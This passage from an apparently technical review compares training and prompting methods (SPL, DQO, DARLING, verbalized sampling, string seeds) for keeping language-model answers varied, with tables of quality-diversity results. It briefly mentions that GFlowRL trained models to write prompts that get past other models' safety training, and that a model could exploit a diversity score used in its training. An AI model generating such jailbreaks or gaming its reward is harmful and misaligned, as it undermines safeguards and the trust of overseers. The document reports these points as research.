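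The experiments with DMPO measure the quality of solutions, not their variety. On visual versions of hard optimization problems, such as finding a short route through many cities, DMPO's solutions scored 43.1% relative to near-optimal ones, compared with 38.9% for FlowRL and 38.4% for GRPO. In mathematics, DMPO averaged 44.5%, GRPO 42.5% and FlowRL 40.2%. FlowRL scored below GRPO here, although it had outperformed GRPO in its own paper. DMPO's policy also had lower entropy than GRPO's, which Li, Li and colleagues interpret as more structured exploration, but this is hardly direct evidence of more variety.

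Sinha and colleagues provide more direct evidence of collapse. They test policies in a grid world with several equally good regions, and fine-tuned language models on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many solutions. The table shows each grid-world policy's distance from the reward-proportional distribution (lower is better) and the share of all valid HypoSpace answers that the language models found.

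| Test | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional grid, distance | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| Four-dimensional grid, distance | 0.00052 | 0.00052 | 0.00037 |
| Causal graphs, answers found | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures, answers found | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean rules, answers found | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

On the two-dimensional grid, GRPO and FlowRL both concentrated on one of four equally good regions. The regions are symmetric, which may be why the two distances are identical. FlowRL's exponential target differs from the one used for scoring, but it would still give the four regions equal probability if the reference policy favored none of them. FlowRL therefore failed to reach its own target when it concentrated on one region.

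A toy test by Liu and colleagues produced the opposite failure. The target had three separate peaks, but after 500 steps FlowRL's samples were spread almost evenly, without forming the peaks. Replacing the normalizer with random noise gave the same result. So reverse KL can't fully explain FlowRL's problems, and the noisy normalizer is a likely contributor. The evidence from language models is also mixed. FlowRL's mathematics solutions were more varied than GRPO's, but it found fewer valid answers on two of the three HypoSpace tasks.

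### What changes with language

Reward-proportional sampling can produce mostly poor answers when they greatly outnumber good ones. Suppose a prompt has one excellent answer with a reward of 1.0 and a thousand poor answers with rewards of 0.1. The poor answers' rewards total 100, so the policy gives the excellent answer only about 1% of the time. Making probability proportional to exp(reward/β) at β = 0.1 would raise its share to 89%. A quality gate that sets low rewards to zero would instead raise it to 100%.

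The zero point and scale of the reward matter too, but they affect the two kinds of target differently. The table shows the share of the better of two answers:

| Rewards | Proportional to reward | Proportional to exp(reward/β), β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 52.6% | 73.1% |
| 11.0 and 10.9 (10 added) | 50.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.2 and 0.1 (0.8 subtracted) | 66.7% | 73.1% |
| 10 and 9 (multiplied by 10) | 52.6% | 99.995% |

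Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point and can be negative, so "proportional to reward" has no definite meaning for them. A developer first has to convert them to positive numbers, such as each response's chance of beating a reference answer.

As with MARA, a target defined over texts also favors an idea with many good wordings over an equally good idea with few. Inverse probability scaling can avoid this by treating each idea as an outcome, which requires grouping texts by meaning. Sinha and colleagues tested a similar case in a grid world with two equally rewarded goals, one reached by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO ended up almost always at the first goal, while their method continued to reach both at similar rates.

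### Matching people's choices

Preference matching sets the policy's probabilities to the choice probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model. If 60% of people prefer a dry joke to a silly one, the policy should tell dry and silly jokes in the ratio 60 to 40. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that adding the policy's entropy to the average reward achieves this in theory. The resulting target is proportional to exp(reward) and doesn't depend on the reference policy. If the reference policy tells 90% dry jokes and 10% silly ones, ordinary training with a KL penalty of weight β = 1 would change the split to 93% and 7%, while preference matching would produce 60% and 40%.

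But ignoring the reference policy also removes its protection against gibberish. A vocabulary of 50,272 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token texts, nearly all of them meaningless. A good answer would need a reward about 108 higher than theirs to be as likely as all of them together. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small language model, this way, its text no longer sounded natural and had a perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary training.

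Their solution applies the entropy term only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference policy, and the usual KL penalty to the rest. The policy then matches preferences among the likely responses, at least in theory, and stays close to the reference policy elsewhere.

### Results on open-ended text

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from mathematics, code, molecules and toy tasks. FlowRL, GFlowRL, DMPO and the two scaling methods have no reported results on the variety of chat answers or stories. GFlowRL trained models to write prompts that get around other models' safety training, but that test measured how often the prompts succeeded.

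*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), an early experiment with GFlowNets on ordinary text, trained a model to continue sentences. The target favored sentences to which the original model assigned high probability, rather than sentences that people preferred. The trained model's sentences were both more likely and more varied than those from the other sampling methods.

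Kwon and colleagues come closer to the usual chat setting with GDPO, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model and checks the balance of flow at every token. They trained OPT models with up to 2.7 billion parameters on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. They used GPT-4 to compare the outputs with the dataset's reference answers, and measured diversity as the average embedding distance between responses, multiplied by 100.

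| Training | Diversity | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.3 | 51.8% ± 1.9 |
| GDPO | 69.0 | 43.7% ± 9.0 |

GDPO nearly doubled diversity, but its win rate was about eight points lower. That estimate is uncertain enough that the true gap could be close to zero or twice as large. On summaries, GDPO's outputs were also more varied but did worse against the other methods, probably because a good summary leaves less room for variation.

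Xiao and colleagues tested the restricted form of preference matching on similar dialogues. With Llama-2-7B, one setting reduced the average mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. Perplexity worsened modestly, from 4.8 to 5.6, but the reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so matching preferences more closely did not clearly make the answers more varied. The entropy figures look like averages per token, and the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens, so the entropy of a whole response may have risen.

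## Comparison with temperature, KL strength and entropy bonuses

A developer can get more varied answers without changing the reward model or the target distribution. Raising the sampling temperature needs no training, and the KL strength β is already part of the objective. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more answers, adds only one term. Some prompts also make a trained model's answers more varied. A new reward is worth adding only if it gives better answers than these methods at the same variety, or more variety at the same quality.

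### What temperature does

A language model writes one token at a time. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. If a single token decided the city in DQO's test, a temperature of 1.4 would change the GRPO model's split between Tokyo and New York from 97-to-3 to about 92-to-8.

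Temperature helps much less when the collapse is severe. With β at 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 gives optimal odds of exp(100) to 1. Even a temperature of 10 would only reduce them to about 22,000 to 1.

Long before that, the text becomes incoherent, because raising the temperature also flattens the probabilities where only one token makes sense. Suppose 1,000 nonsense tokens share 0.1% of the probability at every step. At a temperature of 1, about 90% of 100-token answers contain no nonsense. At 1.4, their share rises to 4.9% per step, and only 0.6% of answers contain none. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a real example from a model trained with DPO. When the model wrote two-sentence stories about a doctor at a temperature of 1.4, one story turned into misspellings and fragments of code.

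Several sampling rules limit this damage by discarding unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. These rules remove most of the nonsense, but they can't bring back an idea that the policy has almost stopped producing. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues) reports that instruction-tuned models keep giving similar answers to open-ended prompts even at high temperatures. It traces part of the problem to the chat template, the fixed markers around each turn of a conversation.

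### KL strength and entropy with two good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' simulation with two good modes shows what β controls. One mode has a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of −4.05 (a probability of 1.7%). The other has a reward of 1.0 and a log reference probability of −5.95 (0.26%). To see what happens to bad answers too, treat each mode as one answer and add 98 others with a reward of 0 and a reference probability of 1% each. These are the optimal policies:

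| Control | Common good answer | Rare, better answer | 98 bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1.7% | 0.3% | 98% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.25 | 24% | 10% | 67% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.132 | 46% | 45% | 9% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.10 | 35% | 64% | 1% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 4% | 96% | about 0% |
| Entropy bonus only, strength 0.25 | 12% | 32% | 57% |
| Entropy bonus only, strength 0.132 | 13% | 83% | 4% |

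The two good answers are equally likely when β times the difference in their log reference probabilities equals the reward gap, so β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. Above that value, the policy gives more probability to the common answer, and below it, to the better one. Each gets at least a third of the probability only when β is between about 0.10 and 0.16.

That range differs from prompt to prompt. If the rewards were only 0.05 apart, the two answers would be equally likely at β = 0.026, but at that β the original pair would have odds of about 2,000 to 1. No single β can balance both pairs, so in practice β mostly determines which good answer dominates.

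An entropy bonus of strength α without a KL penalty makes each answer's probability proportional to exp(reward/α), with no bias toward the common answer. But every bad answer keeps some probability, which is manageable with 98 bad answers but not with the vast number possible in natural language, as Xiao and colleagues found.

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* objects that entropy and diversity bonuses can also rank imperfect policies badly. With an entropy bonus, if answers A and B earn 1 and C earns 0, a policy that gives each a third of the time scores higher than one that always gives A whenever α is above about 0.30.

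### Separating the two parts of the KL penalty

The ordinary KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus:

−β × KL = β × entropy − β × cross-entropy

The cross-entropy is the average of −log p(y) over the policy's answers, where p is the reference probability. It is high when the policy writes text that is unlikely under the reference policy. Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives the two parts separate weights:

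objective = average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

The optimal policy is then proportional to p(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α). Setting α equal to β recovers the standard objective. Otherwise, SPL raises the standard policy's probability for each whole answer to the power β/α and rescales, so α/β acts as a temperature on complete answers.

This "global" temperature preserves the ranking of answers, but token temperature may not. For example, one answer might begin with a word that has a 60% probability and continue with a word that has a 50% probability, while ten other continuations split the remaining 50% equally. A second answer begins with a 40% word and continues with a 70% word that has only one alternative. The first answer is slightly more likely, at 30% against 28%. A token temperature of 2 lowers the first to 13%, because its ten alternatives gain probability, but lowers the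 second only to 27%. A global temperature of 2 would keep the first slightly ahead.

In the two-answer example, raising the global temperature makes bad answers more likely. With β at 0.1, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the good answers' shares from 35% and 64% to 24% and 33%, and the bad answers' share rises from 1% to 43%. Setting α below β works better here. With β = 0.132 and α = 0.1, the good answers get 50% and 49%, and the bad ones get only 1%. The tie between the good answers depends only on β, so lowering α can suppress bad answers without breaking it. But a lower α also makes the odds between any untied pair more extreme, so this isn't a general solution.

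Slocum and colleagues mainly want to stop training from exaggerating majority opinions. If 80% of people prefer one answer, the standard policy at β = 0.1 gives it odds of about a million to 1, assuming equal reference probabilities. With α at 0.2 the odds are still 1,024 to 1, and only α = 1 brings them back to 4 to 1. They found that settings between the standard objective and α = 1 worked best. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the training data, and the researchers suggest that intermediate settings work better partly because some of this disagreement comes from mistakes, which favoring the majority helps correct.

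Their experiments compare SPL directly with sampling controls. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on dialogue preferences, then drew quality-diversity curves by varying SPL's α and DPO's sampling temperature. They also tried DPO with top-k, top-p and min-p. Across nine plots, which paired three quality measures with three diversity measures, SPL did better than DPO with ordinary temperature on all nine and better than every sampling rule on six. Quality still fell eventually as diversity increased, but SPL's answers never became mostly nonsense. SPL is less convenient, though, because each α needs its own training run, while temperature can change with every request.

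On hard grade-school math problems, which had taken more than 64 samples to solve, SPL with 128 attempts beat ordinary DPO by 10% and DPO at a higher temperature by 4%. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

### How the diversity rewards compare

Li and colleagues ran a temperature sweep for DARLING, their reward that multiplies quality by novelty. They sampled 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the original, GRPO and DARLING models at five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. When they plotted variety, measured by Distinct, against NoveltyBench's quality score, DARLING's curve was higher on both than the other two at each model size. Raising GRPO's temperature to 1.2 did not recover the combination of variety and quality that DARLING kept. The sweep doesn't show whether combining a higher temperature with min-p would have come closer to DARLING.

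Chen and colleagues tested DQO, their determinant-based method, in two sweeps. One varied the sampling temperature of the final models, and the other compared models from different points in training. The second is a useful control because stopping early is another easy way to keep a policy near its starting point. DQO had the better trade-off between quality and diversity throughout both sweeps, though quality was again measured by the score used in its training.

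They also included an entropy-based method among their baselines. These are the results for ordinary instructions from Dolly, with ten responses per prompt:

| Training | Distinct 4-grams | Reward, one answer | Reward, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 0.75 | 4.71 | 7.70 |
| DQO, α = 1 | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.74 |
| DQO, α = 1.5 | 0.79 | 5.47 | 8.56 |

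The entropy bonus gave more varied wording than DQO at α = 1 (α here is the weight on diversity) but much lower reward, so this comparison alone doesn't settle which method is better. At α = 1.5 (last row), DQO was ahead of the entropy bonus on all three measures. The entropy bonus also did worse than PPO on the best of ten answers, so its extra variety didn't help someone who picks the best draft.

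On grade-school mathematics, the entropy bonus instead scored slightly higher than DQO, with 77.0% pass@1 and 92.6% pass@10 against DQO's 76.3% and 91.2%. On Dolly, Chen and colleagues' main comparison gives one setting of the entropy bonus but four weights for DQO, so a better-tuned bonus might narrow the gap there.

### Asking for variety in the prompt

Verbalized sampling prompts the model for several answers and a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Verbalized Sampling* because they think human preference data is itself a cause of collapse. In 6,874 pairs of responses rated equally correct, people tended to rate the more typical one as more helpful, with typicality measured by a base model's probabilities.

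If the reward includes b × log p(y) for typicality, the optimal policy raises the reference probability p(y) to the power 1 + b/β. With b and β both at 0.1, reference odds of 9 to 1 between two equally good answers become 81 to 1. Asking for a list changes the task, because the most typical reply to "tell me a joke" is one familiar joke, while the most typical list contains several.

On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling increased embedding diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of a direct request. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

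| Task | Direct request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list accounts for nearly all of the gain. For stories, nearly all of it came with the probabilities.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also varied the temperature from 0.4 to 1.4 on poems with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Verbalized sampling had a better trade-off between diversity and quality than the direct request and the plain list, and adding temperature improved it further. In a test on one model family, the base model's diversity score was 45.4%. After DPO, the model retained 24% of that diversity with the direct request and 67% with verbalized sampling. The basic version of verbalized sampling lowered quality somewhat, though less for larger models.

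*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports less favorable results for verbalized sampling. It compared the method with a plain instruction to generate all the answers, using simple questions with many valid answers. The table shows how much of the answer set the models covered with up to 100 answers.

| Model and place of the instruction | Plain request | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
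| Llama 8B, user prompt | 92.4% | 93.8% |
| Llama 8B, system prompt | 83.0% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o, user prompt | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 76.3% | 77.6% |

Moving the instruction from the system prompt to the user prompt helped in every case, and adding probabilities helped in three of four. Questions like these are more like the joke task than the story task because a model mainly has to avoid repeating itself, which a list makes easy.

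Prompting and changes to the model can also work together. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some of a trained model's layers to their pretrained weights. When every model received the same verbalized-sampling prompt, the restored models gave the most varied answers in all three model families tested, and their answers remained highly accurate.

String seeds create variety within a single answer. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) tells the model to write a random string and use it to choose what to say. To pick among four options, the model might write "k7Q", add up the character codes (107 + 55 + 81 = 243), divide by 4 and use the remainder, 3. For creative prompts, it more often builds a template and uses parts of the string to fill in different details.

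They tested string seeds on NoveltyBench with DeepSeek-R1, drawing eight answers per prompt. The results on the benchmark's curated prompts were:

| Method | Distinct | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Request for diversity, temperature 0.6 | 4.70 | 5.17 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 5.63 | 5.57 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 5.03 | 5.52 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 5.57 | 6.03 |
| String seed, temperature 0.6 | 6.19 | 5.92 |

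String seeds gave the most different answers, but a temperature of 1.0 had slightly higher utility, which measures quality as well as diversity. Utility was still rising at 1.0, so a higher temperature might have scored higher. The comparison also leaves out string seeds at a temperature of 1.0.

Misaki and Akiba warn that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may fail to carry out the calculation. *Forty Shades of Blue*, the MoDA paper, reports problems even at 8 billion. On Qwen3-8B with thinking enabled, string seeds reduced NoveltyBench utility from 4.90 to 0.46, close to the bottom of the scale, although average accuracy on general benchmarks rose from 75.8% to 76.3%. In 100 answers about shades of blue, string seeds produced 16 different shades, compared with 18 from the original model. The method's success with DeepSeek-R1 therefore doesn't carry over to every model.

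### What a fair test would need

A fair comparison would give the simple controls as much tuning as the new reward. That means trying several β values, entropy weights and stopping points, then sampling each model at several temperatures, with and without a rule such as min-p. Every model should get the same prompts, including requests for a list.

The test should compare whole quality-diversity curves, since two single points often can't be ranked. It needs a diversity measure and a quality judge that played no part in training, human raters for both, and several training runs with different random seeds. Here is how the main comparisons for four trained methods measure up:

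| Method and study | Whole curves | Separate diversity measure | Separate quality judge | Human raters | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARLING, Li and colleagues | Yes | Partly, shares training labels | Yes | No | One model per method |
| DQO, Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Variety only, 18 prompts | One result per setting |
| MoDA, *Forty Shades of Blue* | No, single settings | Partly, also trains on embedding distance | Yes, for benchmark accuracy | No | Three seeds |
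| SPL, Slocum and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | One curve per method |

SPL comes closest to meeting the conditions on measurement, partly because it never trains on a diversity score that the model could exploit. Gao and colleagues' test of Team-GRPO also meets two of the harder conditions by using three runs and an outside judge of both variety and quality. Among the prompting studies, Zhang, Yu and colleagues provide temperature curves, a separate quality judge and human ratings of variety but not quality.

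Comparisons that tune every method equally are harder to find. Slocum and colleagues swept the temperature for every sampling rule but kept each rule's cutoff at a recommended value. Li and colleagues tried GRPO and DARLING each with and without dividing by the standard deviation, which is fairer than changing only the new method.

Of the three alternatives, KL strength has been tested least against these methods on chat prompts. DARLING's chat runs used β = 0.001, and the SPL curves hold β at 0.1. Training GRPO at several larger values of β, with a temperature sweep for each, would give a stronger baseline for DARLING than the single GRPO curve it outperformed.
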